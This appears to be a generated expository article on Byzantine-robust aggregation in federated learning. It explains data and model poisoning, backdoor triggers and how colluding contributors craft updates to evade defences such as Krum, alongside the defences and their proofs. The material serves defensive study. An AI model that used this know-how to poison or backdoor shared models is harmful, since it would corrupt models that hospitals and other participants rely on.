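# Robust aggregation against poisoned training contributions, and what it assumes about the model curator

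## What is a poisoned contribution, and what does the model curator do?

Robust aggregation is a group of methods for training one machine-learning model on contributions from many parties when some contributions may be corrupted. Corruption can be accidental, as when a machine stalls or a clinic mislabels its records. Researchers call it poisoning when someone corrupts contributions to damage or steer the model. The problem arises wherever no single organisation holds all the data, for example when phones jointly improve a keyboard's word suggestions, card companies pool data on defaults, or hospitals want a common diagnostic model but are not allowed to share patient records with one another.

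A robust method only has to keep the finished model close to the one the honest parties would have produced by themselves. It does not have to identify who sent the poisoned contributions. Terms like "damage" assume that someone has decided what the model is for and how to tell a good one from a bad one. The curator makes those decisions, and defences differ a good deal in how much they require of the curator.

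### Training in rounds

A model is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. For example, a model might take a chest X-ray and return a probability of pneumonia. A loss function measures the mismatch between the model's answers and the correct ones as a single number, and training is the search for parameters that make this number small. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. Moving the parameters a small enough step in the direction opposite the gradient therefore lowers the loss.

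Computing the exact gradient is slow because it requires a pass through every training example. In practice, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a random batch, computes its gradient, takes a step and draws again. The batch gradient is a noisy estimate of the exact gradient, but it is right on average, and its typical error shrinks with the square root of the batch size.

The same arithmetic splits easily across machines. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe one round as follows. A server sends the current parameters xₜ to n workers. Each worker draws examples from its own share of the data, computes a gradient estimate Vᵢ and returns it. The server applies a function F to the n vectors it has received and takes a step of size γₜ:

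xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

Then the next round begins. The aggregation rule, F, is usually the average. This is sensible when the workers are honest, because the average of many independent noisy estimates is less noisy than any one of them.

Federated learning is the version of this in which the data never leave their owners. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with mobile phones in mind. Each phone trains the shared model on its own data and sends only the result to a server, which averages the results from all the phones. Because each phone does more work between messages, this method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than synchronised SGD. The server usually gives more weight to participants with more examples. The method is commonly called FedAvg, and *A Bayesian Incentive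 Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) still treats it as the standard baseline but warns that it is not robust.

A contribution is anything a participant supplies to training, such as examples, a gradient or a model update. In federated learning, the server receives updates but not the data used to compute them, so it cannot check a participant's calculation by repeating it.

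### Contributor, curator and server

In the federated systems that large companies run, one organisation defines the data format and learning objective and also coordinates the training. Google does both for its keyboard. *Dancing in the Dark* (Fung, Grant and colleagues, 2018) separates these two jobs. Once the participants have agreed on an objective, the party that set it does not have to run the training as well.

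The resulting arrangement is "brokered learning", which Fung and Beschastnikh set out more compactly in *Brokered Agreements in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (2019). A curator defines the task, data providers contribute updates, and a neutral broker, which is a server in the sense used above, collects and combines them. Fung and Beschastnikh assume that the broker is "honest-but-curious", meaning that it follows its instructions but will inspect whatever it receives.

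They were concerned more with privacy than with poisoning. They thought it unwise to rely on the curator to protect people's data, because a curator wants the most accurate model it can get and gains nothing from protecting the data. But the division is just as useful for thinking about corrupted contributions, since it shows who has to be trusted with what.

In an example from Fung and colleagues, regulations forbid hospitals to share records. None of the hospitals wants to host the infrastructure for a joint model, and none has the others' trust to coordinate the analysis. So they define the learning task together, one of them agrees to deploy the broker, and the others that are willing join and send updates. Here every hospital is a contributor, the group as a whole is the curator, and one member also looks after the server. The roles remain distinct even though the same hospital can hold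 more than one. In another of their examples, a credit agency could curate a model of card defaults, a commercial firm could run the broker, and the card companies would supply the updates.

In TorMentor, the prototype that Fung and colleagues built, the curator specifies the type of model, the format of the data and an acceptable range for the number of contributors. The curator also supplies a validation set, which contains examples with answers that the curator believes to be right. The broker treats this set as the ground truth for judging contributions. If an update makes the model noticeably worse on those examples, the broker penalises the sender.

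Choosing the validation set gives the curator a lot of power. Suppose the hospitals let one large teaching hospital choose the validation X-rays, and it picks only images of adults. An update from a children's hospital might then lower the measured accuracy even though nobody has done anything wrong. Fung and colleagues concede that the approach is prone to bias, and that a hostile curator could submit a junk validation set to attack the contributors.

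Much of the theory uses a simpler model, in which the central server is trustworthy and the participants are suspect. Blanchard and colleagues assume in a footnote that the server is reliable, and add that standard replication techniques could remove this single point of failure. Replication protects against server breakdowns but doesn't help if the curator has chosen the wrong objective.

### What a dishonest contributor can send

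A dishonest hospital can interfere in two ways. In data poisoning, it corrupts its data, for instance by swapping the labels "pneumonia" and "healthy" on some of its X-rays, and then follows the training procedure faithfully. In model poisoning, it ignores its data and sends the server whatever vector it likes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025) makes the same distinction by what the attacker controls, which is part of the training data in data poisoning and the model's parameters, through malicious updates, in model poisoning.

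Attackers do not always control the labels. Anyone can submit a file to a service that collects malware samples, but the service labels it with its own antivirus tools. An attacker in that position has to rely on altering the examples themselves, and such attacks are called clean-label poisoning.

The difference in danger between the hospital that sends arbitrary vectors and the one that relabels X-rays may be smaller than it seems, even though relabelled X-rays still yield a genuine gradient of some data set. Corrupted data do harm through the gradient they produce, and *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) points to a line of work that suggests an equivalence between attacks on gradients and attacks on data, even when a single machine does all the training. If that is right, results about vectors are also relevant to ordinary data sets.

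Attacks also differ in their purpose. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, sort data poisoning into three categories:

- An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the model's error on ordinary inputs generally. NIST calls this an availability attack, since the result is a model that nobody can use.
- A targeted attack aims at particular inputs, such as the X-rays of one patient, and leaves the rest alone.
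- A backdoor attack teaches the model to react to a trigger. The attacker adds a pattern, perhaps a small patch in the corner of the image, to some training examples and gives them all the label it wants. The trained model behaves normally until somebody shows it an image with the patch.

The curator's chances of noticing an attack depend heavily on its purpose. An availability attack lowers the usual measures of accuracy, so routine monitoring will usually reveal it. In federated learning, it also tends to require control of a large percentage of the participants, according to NIST. Targeted attacks are notoriously hard to defend against, and a backdoored model can score well on clean test images because none of them contains the trigger. But a backdoor attacker must get the trigger into the inputs after deployment as well as before, and most backdoors planted through updates fade if the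 compromised participants stop taking part regularly.

NIST considers poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires some control over training, but it lists several cases. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than 24 hours of conversation with users on Twitter. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter. Someone also caused VirusTotal to misclassify a ransomware family by submitting many similar but not identical samples of it through a virus-sharing platform. All three systems kept learning after release from what strangers sent them, so the strangers didn't need to break into anything.

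### Where the word "Byzantine" comes from

Researchers who want guarantees usually assume that some contributors may send anything at all, rather than modeling each of these attacks separately. They call such contributors Byzantine, a term from Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982). *The Byzantine Generals Problem* presents a problem about unreliable computers as a story about generals whose armies surround a city. The generals must agree on a plan and can communicate only by messenger, but some of them may be traitors, who "may do anything they wish".

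Lamport and colleagues set two conditions. All loyal generals must decide on the same plan, and a small number of traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one. They worked out the first condition in detail and showed that, if traitors can falsify the messages they pass on, meeting it requires more than two-thirds of the generals to be loyal. They declined to formalise the second condition because that would mean saying precisely what a bad plan is. Instead, they recommended that the generals combine their opinions by a robust method, such as a majority vote or a median.

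In machine learning with a reliable server, agreement is guaranteed because the server sends every participant the same parameters. The remaining problem is the condition left undefined in 1982, which much of the later mathematics tries to define. The required share of honest contributors also falls to a simple majority. Bareilles and colleagues show that a robust rule requires n > 2f, where n is the number of contributors and f is the largest number of them that may be Byzantine.

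The assumption is deliberately pessimistic. In the model of Blanchard and colleagues, Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule, see the vectors that everyone else has sent, and may collude. The assumption also covers accidental problems, such as stalled processes or a skewed share of the data, but not a wrong value of f. Where people can join anonymously, one attacker may enrol under many names (a sybil attack), and every false name adds to the number of Byzantine contributors.

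### Why averaging fails

Against an adversary of this kind the average offers no protection whatever. Blanchard and colleagues proved in 2017 that a single Byzantine contributor can force it to any value, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let the rule be any weighted sum with non-zero weights,

F(V₁, …, Vₙ) = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ.

The plain average is the case in which every weight is 1/n. Let contributor n be the attacker, and let U be the vector it wants the server to obtain. It sends

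Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

In the sum, the term λₙVₙ then equals U minus the honest contributors' terms. Those terms cancel, so F = U.

Suppose five hospitals train a model that has a single parameter. Four are honest and send gradients of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1, which add up to 4.2. The fifth is an attacker that wants the average to be −3, so it sends 5 × (−3) − 4.2 = −19.2, which brings the total to −15. The four honest gradients average 1.05, so the model moves in the wrong direction and nearly three times as far as it should.

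Reducing the attacker's weight does not help, because the attacker can send a proportionally longer vector. Keeping the other contributions secret helps little. An attacker who cannot see them can no longer hit U exactly, but any change in its vector still shifts the result in proportion, so it can push the model as far as it likes. The server could set λₙ to zero, but Blanchard and colleagues note that this requires a way to detect the attacker.

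In this example, any server would spot −19.2 next to four numbers close to 1. But a server that acts on this is no longer using a weighted sum with fixed weights, and an attacker who knows about the check will send something less conspicuous, perhaps 0.7, in every round. How much harm the attacker can do within such limits is a much harder question than the one the proof settles.

### Three kinds of defence

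A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with a function whose output stays near the average of the honest contributions, whichever f contributions are corrupt. Examples are the median and Krum, which selects one vector that lies close to many others. A validation-based defence accepts or weights each contribution by how it affects the model's performance on data the curator trusts, or by how well it agrees with that data. An outlier-based defence removes or down-weights contributions that are statistically unusual among those received.

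These categories overlap, since a rule that ignores remote vectors is also a sort of outlier filter, but their assumptions differ. Distance-based rules rely on honest contributions lying close together, as *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) points out, while filters rely on malicious ones being visibly odd. FLTrust weights updates by their similarity to a reference gradient and, according to *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), requires the server to hold a clean and representative validation set.

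In 2018, Fung and colleagues hoped that outlier detection would make the curator's validation set unnecessary. They thought that robust learning methods needed stronger assumptions about the curator, who would have to specify a ground-truth model. That second view is hard to reconcile with the aggregation rules above. The works they cite for it are older than Krum, which needs only the contributions and a value for f from the curator.

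## How do robust aggregation rules combine contributions without knowing which are poisoned?

A robust aggregation rule uses only the n vectors and the number f. It can work because most of the vectors are honest estimates of the same gradient, and those estimates should lie fairly close together.

Suppose seven contributors each send a single number and the server allows for two dishonest ones, so n = 7 and f = 2. The honest values are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.04. The two attackers both send 10. The plain average of all seven is 3.6, three times the largest honest value. A good rule should return something close to 1.04.

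### Sorting one coordinate at a time

When each contributor sends a single number, the obvious remedy is to take the median. The fourth of the seven sorted values is 1.1, and it would still be 1.1 if the attackers had sent values of ten million. As long as fewer than half the contributors are dishonest, the median lies within the range of the honest values.

A real contribution contains one number, or coordinate, for every parameter of the model. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two rules that treat each coordinate separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of everyone's first coordinate, then of everyone's second, and so on. The trimmed mean deletes a fixed share of the largest and smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. The share must be at least f/n, so in the example the server cuts two values from each end.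 That leaves 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.1. The trimming removes both 10s, but it also removes two honest values because the server does not know which end the attackers are at.

Trimming keeps some of the benefit of averaging. A median uses only the one or two central values, whereas a trimmed mean averages the n − 2f values left after trimming, so part of their noise cancels out. Yin and colleagues proved error bounds for both rules, and only the median's bound includes a term that shrinks when each contributor has more data but not when more contributors join.

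*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software library of robust rules, gives an example with three coordinates. Three honest contributors send (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), and one attacker sends their average with the signs reversed, (−4, −5, −6). The plain average of all four is (2, 2.5, 3). Dropping the highest and lowest values in each coordinate and averaging the rest gives (2.5, 3.5, 4.5). The honest average is (4, 5, 6), so trimming undoes only a quarter to a half of the damage, because it removes the highest honest values along with the attacker's low ones.

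### One centre for whole vectors

Working coordinate by coordinate can produce a vector that resembles nobody's contribution. If three contributors send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0) and the model does not move at all. The geometric median treats each contribution as a single point in space instead. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, define it as the point y that minimises

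‖y − V₁‖ + ‖y − V₂‖ + … + ‖y − Vₙ‖,

where ‖y − Vᵢ‖ is the straight-line distance from y to contribution i. If the distances were squared, the answer would be the plain average, on which a vector ten times as far away pulls ten times as hard. Without the squares, every vector pulls equally hard at any distance, so the result depends on where most of the vectors are. Chen and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. For numbers on a line the geometric median is the ordinary median, which is again 1.1 in the example.

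They also give a limit on how far the geometric median can stray. If a ball of radius r contains more than half of the vectors, and a share α lies outside it, the geometric median is within C·r of the ball's centre, where C = 2(1 − α)/(1 − 2α). In the example, the five honest values are all within 0.16 of 1.04 and the other two of the seven are outside, so C is 10/3 and the result cannot be more than about 0.53 from 1.04, whatever the attackers send. The actual error is 0.06. The limit loosens quickly as the attackers' share approaches half. With 45% of the vectors outside the ball, C is 11.

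The geometric median has no exact general formula, so a server has to approximate it in repeated steps. The approximation adds an error that can grow with the length of the longest vector, which an attacker controls. Chen and colleagues therefore discard very long vectors before approximating the median.

In their method, the server first divides the contributors into k groups and averages within each group, then takes the geometric median of the k averages. Averaging within groups reduces noise, but one attacker can corrupt a whole group's average, so k has to be somewhat larger than 2f. With seven contributors and f = 2, that means at least five groups, so grouping reduces noise very little. If 10 out of 1,000 phones are hostile, the server can form 25 groups of 40, and at least 15 of the groups will have no hostile phones.

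### Choosing a vector that somebody sent

Another approach is to select one of the contributions. The natural choice is the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. Blanchard and colleagues pointed out that this rule tolerates one attacker but not two. The sum of squared distances is lowest at the average of all the vectors, so the rule selects the vector nearest to that average. A lone attacker who sends a remote vector moves the average only part of the way towards it, so some honest vector is still nearer to the average.

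Two attackers can work together, with one giving up any chance of being selected to make the other's value look central. In the example, suppose one sends 54.8 and the other sends 10. The seven values then average exactly 10, so the rule selects 10. This attack also works because the rule squares the distances. With plain distances, the rule would select 1.1, whose total is 63.1, over 10, whose total is 89.6.

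A safer method is to examine every group of n − f vectors, find the most tightly packed one and average it. In the original example there are 21 groups of five. The honest group is the tightest, and its average is exactly 1.04. But there can be too many groups to check. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, calculated that 57 contributors with f = 27 would produce about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ groups. Checking a billion groups per second would take more than five months for each round of training.

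Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, is a compromise. It gives each vector a score,

s(i) = the sum of ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 vectors Vⱼ nearest to Vᵢ,

and outputs the vector with the lowest score. In the example each value has three neighbours to count:

| Value | Three nearest other values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.06 |
| 1.0 (both) | 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 | 0 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
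| 1.1 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03 |
| 1.2 | 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09 |
| 10 (both) | 10, 1.2, 1.1 | 0 + 77.44 + 79.21 = 156.65 |

Krum picks 1.0. It defeats collusion through the number of neighbours each score counts. For each honest contributor there are n − f − 1 other honest ones, one more than the score counts, so its score never has to include a distant vector. An attacker has at most f − 1 other attackers, too few to make up the count, so its vector can get a low score only by lying close to honest ones. The attack with 54.8 and 10 now fails because the three nearest neighbours of 10 are all honest, which gives it a score of 237.65.

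The proof requires n > 2f + 2, so f = 2 requires at least seven contributors. Krum can still select a poisoned vector, but the proof shows that any such vector must be near the true gradient. This guarantee holds only while the noise in the honest gradients is small compared with the gradient itself.

### Using more of the honest work

Krum keeps one vector and discards the rest, including nearly all the honest contributions. MultiKrum averages the m vectors with the lowest scores. With m = 5 in the example, it averages the five honest values and returns exactly 1.04.

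Blanchard and colleagues described a slower version in 2017, which removes each winner and scores the remaining vectors again. They also mentioned scoring once and taking the best m, which is now the usual definition, but left open whether this was robust. Practitioners preferred it to Krum for years before Bareilles and colleagues proved it robust in February 2026. Their proof covers any n > 2f and any m up to n − f, and assumes each vector is scored using n − f − 1 neighbours instead of n − f − 2.

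Bulyan addresses a weakness that Krum shares with other distance-based rules. A distance is a single number, so two vectors that differ slightly in every coordinate can be as far apart as two that differ enormously in one. If a model has a million parameters and honest vectors typically differ by 0.01 in each coordinate, the distance between two of them is 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. An attacker can copy an honest vector and add 10 to a single coordinate, and the result will be no further from the original than another honest vector would be. The error in that coordinate is a thousand times the typical difference, and this factor grows with the square root of the number of parameters.

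El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed Bulyan in 2018 as a second layer on top of a rule such as Krum. It has two steps:

1. Run Krum, move the winner to a separate set, and repeat on what remains until the set has n − 2f vectors.
2. In each coordinate, find the median of the selected vectors and average the n − 4f values closest to it.

A vector with an extreme value in one coordinate may survive the first step, but the second step will exclude that value. Bulyan also needs a larger honest majority. It requires n ≥ 4f + 3, which leaves at least three values to average in each coordinate. Tolerating two attackers therefore requires 11 contributors, so Bulyan cannot handle the example. With seven contributors, it tolerates one attacker.

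Bulyan can also slow learning when nobody attacks. In 2018 tests with 39 honest workers and f set to 9, models learned more slowly with Bulyan than with averaging when each worker used very small batches. The gap had mostly closed at batches of 24 images for handwritten digits and 36 for small colour photographs.

### Limiting influence instead of removing vectors

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) showed in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that several of these rules can fail even without an attacker. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum all return a value in the middle of the contributions, which is not always near the average. For example, if an odd number of honest contributors each send +1 or −1 with equal probability, the true average is 0, but the median and Krum can return only +1 or −1.

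They saw the same thing in training. Half of their images of handwritten digits belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. All the workers were honest and drew from this same mixture, using one image at a time. The models trained with these three rules learned only the two most common classes, which capped their accuracy at 75%. This limit did not apply to the trimmed mean or to centred clipping, the rule that Karimireddy and colleagues designed.

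Centred clipping keeps every contribution but limits how far each can pull. The server starts from a reference point v, normally the aggregate from the previous round, and chooses a radius τ. It then computes

v + (1/n) · Σ (Vᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖Vᵢ − v‖).

The rule measures each contribution's deviation from v, shortens any deviation longer than τ to length τ, averages the results and adds that average to v. Suppose the previous round gave v = 1.0 and the server sets τ = 0.3. The honest deviations are −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Both attackers deviate by 9, which the server cuts to 0.3. The seven deviations add up to 0.8, so the result is 1.0 + 0.8/7, or about 1.11. No attacker can move the result by more than τ/n, however extreme its vector.

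The method takes little compute because it doesn't sort contributions or compare them in pairs. Karimireddy and colleagues add that a server can combine it with secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that lets the server see only the sum of the contributions. But their proof covers only up to about 10% Byzantine contributors, well below the two in seven in the example. The method also takes longer from a poor starting point. Starting from v = 0 with the same radius, it takes four passes to reach 1.09.

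Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, object that a suitable radius depends on how noisy the gradients are, which a server usually doesn't know. Karimireddy and colleagues had found that accuracy was very stable for radii from 0.1 to 1,000, but only in one setting. That is encouraging, but it seems too little evidence for a curator to assume that any radius will work.

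### An attacker who stays close

Now suppose the attackers are harder to spot because both send 1.2, the same value as one honest contributor. The three nearest neighbours of each 1.2 are the other two 1.2s and the 1.1, so its score is 0 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.01. The lowest score among the other values is still 0.02, so Krum picks 1.2. That is 0.16 above the honest average, a larger error than when the attackers sent 10. If both had sent 1.3 instead, Krum would have picked 1.0 again.

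The table compares the rules under both attacks. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) lists the amount of computation for most of them. An entry such as O(dn) means that the computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters d times the number of contributors n. The limit on f shows when a proof of robustness applies. Researchers measure the size of the remaining error separately, using the robustness coefficient.

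| Rule | Limit on f | Cost per round | Attackers send 10 | Attackers send 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | none tolerated | O(dn) | 3.6 | 1.09 |
| Coordinate-wise median | f < n/2 | O(dn) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean | f < n/2 | O(dn log n) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Geometric median, to accuracy ε | f < n/2 | O(dn + d/ε²) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Krum | 2f + 2 < n | O(dn²) | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| MultiKrum, m = 5 | f < n/2 | O(dn²) | 1.04 | 1.12 |
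| Bulyan | 4f + 3 ≤ n | O(dn²) | needs n ≥ 11 | needs n ≥ 11 |
| Centred clipping, v = 1.0, τ = 0.3 | proved to about n/10 | O(dn) | 1.11 | 1.09 |

The computation each rule requires grows in proportion to d, which matters most when a model has billions of parameters. Krum and its relatives also have a factor of n² because they compare every pair of contributions. This is trivial for seven hospitals but means about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 phones.

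Against the attackers who send 1.2, the plain average does better than every robust rule except centred clipping, which ties with it because no deviation is large enough to clip. Robust rules protect against large errors but can do little about a value that an honest contributor might have sent. The outcome also depends on small design choices. If Krum counted four neighbours, as Bareilles and colleagues do, it would pick 1.1 here.

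### How momentum exposes a steady bias

An error of 0.16 in a single round does little harm. But attackers can push in the same direction for thousands of rounds, while the noise in honest contributions is random and cancels out over time. Published attacks that hide inside this noise have defeated several of the rules above.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the problem is not specific to any one rule. They considered all methods that treat each round's contributions as an anonymous pile, without tracking who sent what in earlier rounds. For any such method, there is a training problem on which the final error stays at or above a level proportional to

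δσ²/μ,

however long training continues. Here δ is the Byzantine share of contributors, σ² is the variance of the noise in an honest gradient, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Such problems exist even among simple bowl-shaped losses, on which ordinary SGD works well.

The formula suggests a remedy, which is to reduce the noise. Instead of its latest gradient gₜ, each honest contributor sends its momentum, a running average of its past gradients:

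mₜ = β·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)·gₜ.

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets the length of the memory. Roughly speaking, the contributor averages its last 1/(1 − β) gradients, or about a hundred when β = 0.99. The random errors in those hundred gradients mostly cancel, so the variance falls by a factor of about a hundred and the typical error by a factor of about ten. A bias that an attacker adds every round does not cancel, because it always points the same way.

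In the example, suppose the spread among the honest values is all sampling noise and the true gradient hardly changes over a hundred rounds. The honest momenta would then cluster about ten times more tightly around 1.04, perhaps at 1.026, 1.036, 1.036, 1.046 and 1.056. The attackers' 1.2 is now far from the honest values. Its Krum score is about 0.044, against 0.0002 for 1.036, so Krum picks 1.036. The attackers can respond by sending 1.056, but then they gain only a tenth of what they gained before.

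Contributors have to do the averaging before the server combines anything. Applying momentum to the aggregate on the server is too late, because the aggregation rule has already run on noisy vectors.

The parameters change every round, so a longer memory gives more weight to gradients computed at outdated parameters. Farhadkhani and colleagues distinguish two effects of raising β: the honest momenta draw closer to one another, but their average moves further from the current gradient. Their proof balances the two by setting β = √(1 − 24γL), which allows a longer memory when steps are smaller. Here γ is the step size and L limits how quickly the gradient can change as the parameters move.

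In tests published in 2022, they trained small image classifiers with five attackers among 15 or 25 workers. Robust rules combined with high momentum (β = 0.99) reached about the same accuracy under all four attacks as training without attackers. Without momentum (β = 0), some of the attacks did serious damage despite the same rules. Momentum alone was not enough either, since a filter that failed their test of robustness did badly with and without it. Centred clipping was erratic. High momentum protected it against one attack but made it much worse against contributors who had swapped their labels.

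Later work has kept the combination. González and colleagues' library includes MultiKrum, both kinds of median, the trimmed mean and centred clipping. It also includes bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing, which blend contributions before aggregation to handle differences in contributors' data. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) adds a second running average on top of the first. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), the server still applies a robust rule to the contributors' momenta, but then updates the model with Muon, a newer optimiser.

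Momentum requires contributors who come back, because a phone that takes part in only one round has no past gradients to average. Karimireddy and colleagues also assume that the same contributors are Byzantine throughout. If attackers could take over a different set in each round, the lower bound would apply to every method, including those that use past gradients. The researchers suggest registering participants in advance, which would also make it harder for one attacker to enrol under many names.

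## What do the mathematical guarantees promise?

Unlike a test against particular attacks, a proof covers every vector an attacker might send, so it can show that untested attacks would fail. Proofs about robust training usually have two stages. The first bounds how far the aggregate can be from the average of the honest contributions in a single round, and the second derives how errors of that size affect the model over many rounds.

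### From an angle to a ratio

Blanchard and colleagues published Krum in 2017 together with a definition of what a robust rule should achieve. Let g be the true gradient and E[F] the rule's output averaged over the randomness in the honest gradients. The rule is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if, whatever f contributors send,

⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0.

Here α is an angle of less than 90 degrees, and the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. Small steps using such an aggregate therefore reduce the loss on average. A more technical condition limits the second, third and fourth moments of the output to prevent it from occasionally being enormous.

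Krum meets this definition if the honest gradients are independent draws from one distribution, n > 2f + 2, and the noise is small compared with the true gradient. For 20 contributors and f = 4, the true gradient must be at least about 9.55 times as long as the typical error in one honest gradient. The true gradient shrinks towards zero near a minimum, so the condition eventually fails at any fixed batch size.

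The definition is also pass or fail. Two rules can both be resilient although one is far more accurate.

In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues replaced the angle with a ratio. Take any set S of n − f contributors, who might be the honest ones. Write V̄(S) for the average of their contributions and Var(S) for the variance, which is the average squared distance of those contributions from V̄(S). A rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for all possible contributions and every such set S,

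‖F(V₁, …, Vₙ) − V̄(S)‖² ≤ κ · Var(S).

In the earlier example with seven contributors, the five honest values had an average of 1.04 and a variance of 0.0104. When both attackers sent 1.2, Krum returned 1.2. Its squared error was 0.0256, about 2.5 times the variance, so κ must be at least about 2.5 for that version of Krum with n = 7 and f = 2.

A rule that satisfies the inequality with κ = 8 also satisfies it with κ = 100, so this definition does not give each rule a single number. Bareilles and colleagues fixed that in February 2026 by taking the smallest κ that works:

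κ*(F) = sup ‖F(V₁, …, Vₙ) − V̄(S)‖² / Var(S).

The supremum (sup) runs over all possible contributions and all sets S of n − f contributors, so κ* is the worst possible ratio of squared error to honest variance. For the plain average, this ratio can be arbitrarily large. If everyone in S sends the same vector, Var(S) is zero, so a rule with a finite κ* must return exactly that vector.

### Why every rule has a limit

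Suppose 20 contributors each send one number and f = 10. Ten send 0 and ten send 1. A robust rule must return 0 if the honest group is the ten who sent 0, and 1 if it is the ten who sent 1. No rule can do both, because it receives the same inputs in either case. A larger f makes the problem worse.

Now let f = 4, with sixteen contributors sending 0 and four sending 1. If the four who sent 1 are the attackers, the honest contributors all agree, so the rule must return 0. But the attackers might instead be four of the sixteen who sent 0. The server receives the same twenty numbers in both cases, so the rule still returns 0. The honest values are now twelve 0s and four 1s, with an average of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. The squared error is 0.0625, one third of the variance, so no rule can have a coefficient below one third.

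In general, with f attackers among n contributors, this floor is κ* ≥ f/(n − 2f). With 20 contributors, it rises from about 0.06 for one attacker to 4.5 for nine.

A robust rule can introduce error even when nobody attacks. If all twenty contributors are honest, the true average is 0.2 and the variance is 0.16, but the rule still has to return 0. The squared error is then a quarter of the variance. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, credit Yang and colleagues with the general result that a rule able to tolerate f attackers among n contributors has a coefficient of at least f/(n − f) when there are no attackers.

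### Twenty contributors, four of them Byzantine

For most rules nobody has yet calculated κ* exactly, so the table gives upper and lower limits for n = 20 and f = 4. An upper limit needs a proof that covers all possible contributions, while a lower limit needs only one bad example. The last column is the square root of the upper limit, which is the largest error that limit allows, in units of the honest spread (the square root of the honest variance).

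| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most | Largest error, in honest spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber-type rule | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.33 | 2.67 | 1.6 |
| MultiKrum, m = 16 | 1.33 | 4.43 | 2.1 |
| Geometric median | 1.29 | 7.11 | 2.7 |
| Krum | 1.29 | 7.77 | 2.8 |

Krum's lower limit comes from an example in which the honest contributors are almost evenly split. Nine send 1 and seven send 0, so the honest average is 0.5625 and the variance is about 0.246. Four attackers also send 0, which gives 0 an eleven-to-nine majority. Krum returns 0, and its squared error is 1.29 times the variance. The geometric median also returns 0, so the same limit applies to it.

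Four attackers can mislead MultiKrum when twelve honest contributors send 0 and four send −1. The attackers all send a number just below 1, which is slightly nearer to the twelve 0s than the honest −1s are. MultiKrum therefore keeps all four attackers' values, discards the four honest −1s and returns almost 0.25, although the honest average is −0.25. The squared error is 1.33 times the variance of the honest values.

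Bareilles and colleagues think MultiKrum's better upper limit supports practitioners' preference for it. The support is weak at these numbers because the two ranges overlap almost completely. For example, Krum's coefficient could be 1.3 and MultiKrum's 4. The researchers also left the exact coefficients of the trimmed mean and both kinds of median as an open problem.

The Huber-type rule, which is related to centred clipping, comes from *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026). Its upper limit of 2f/(n − 3f) is three times the floor here.

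The differences matter more when attackers are rare. With 1,000 contributors and f = 10, the trimmed mean's coefficient is at most 0.06, while Krum's is still at least 1.02. Krum returns a single contribution, which is typically about one spread from the average, however few attackers there are.

Nearest-neighbour mixing can fix this. The server replaces each contribution with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, including itself, before applying the rule. Allouah and colleagues proved that mixing changes a rule's coefficient from κ to at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f). For Krum with 1,000 contributors and f = 10, the upper limit falls from 5.9 to 0.56. With 20 contributors and f = 4, it rises from 7.77 to 17.5, so the proof doesn't justify mixing in that case, although it might still help in practice.

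### What the coefficient means for one step

Suppose the honest gradients have an average of length 10 and a spread of 3. With MultiKrum, the aggregate is at most 2.1 × 3 = 6.3 away from that average. Its direction is therefore within about 39 degrees of the average's, and a small enough training step lowers the honest contributors' loss.

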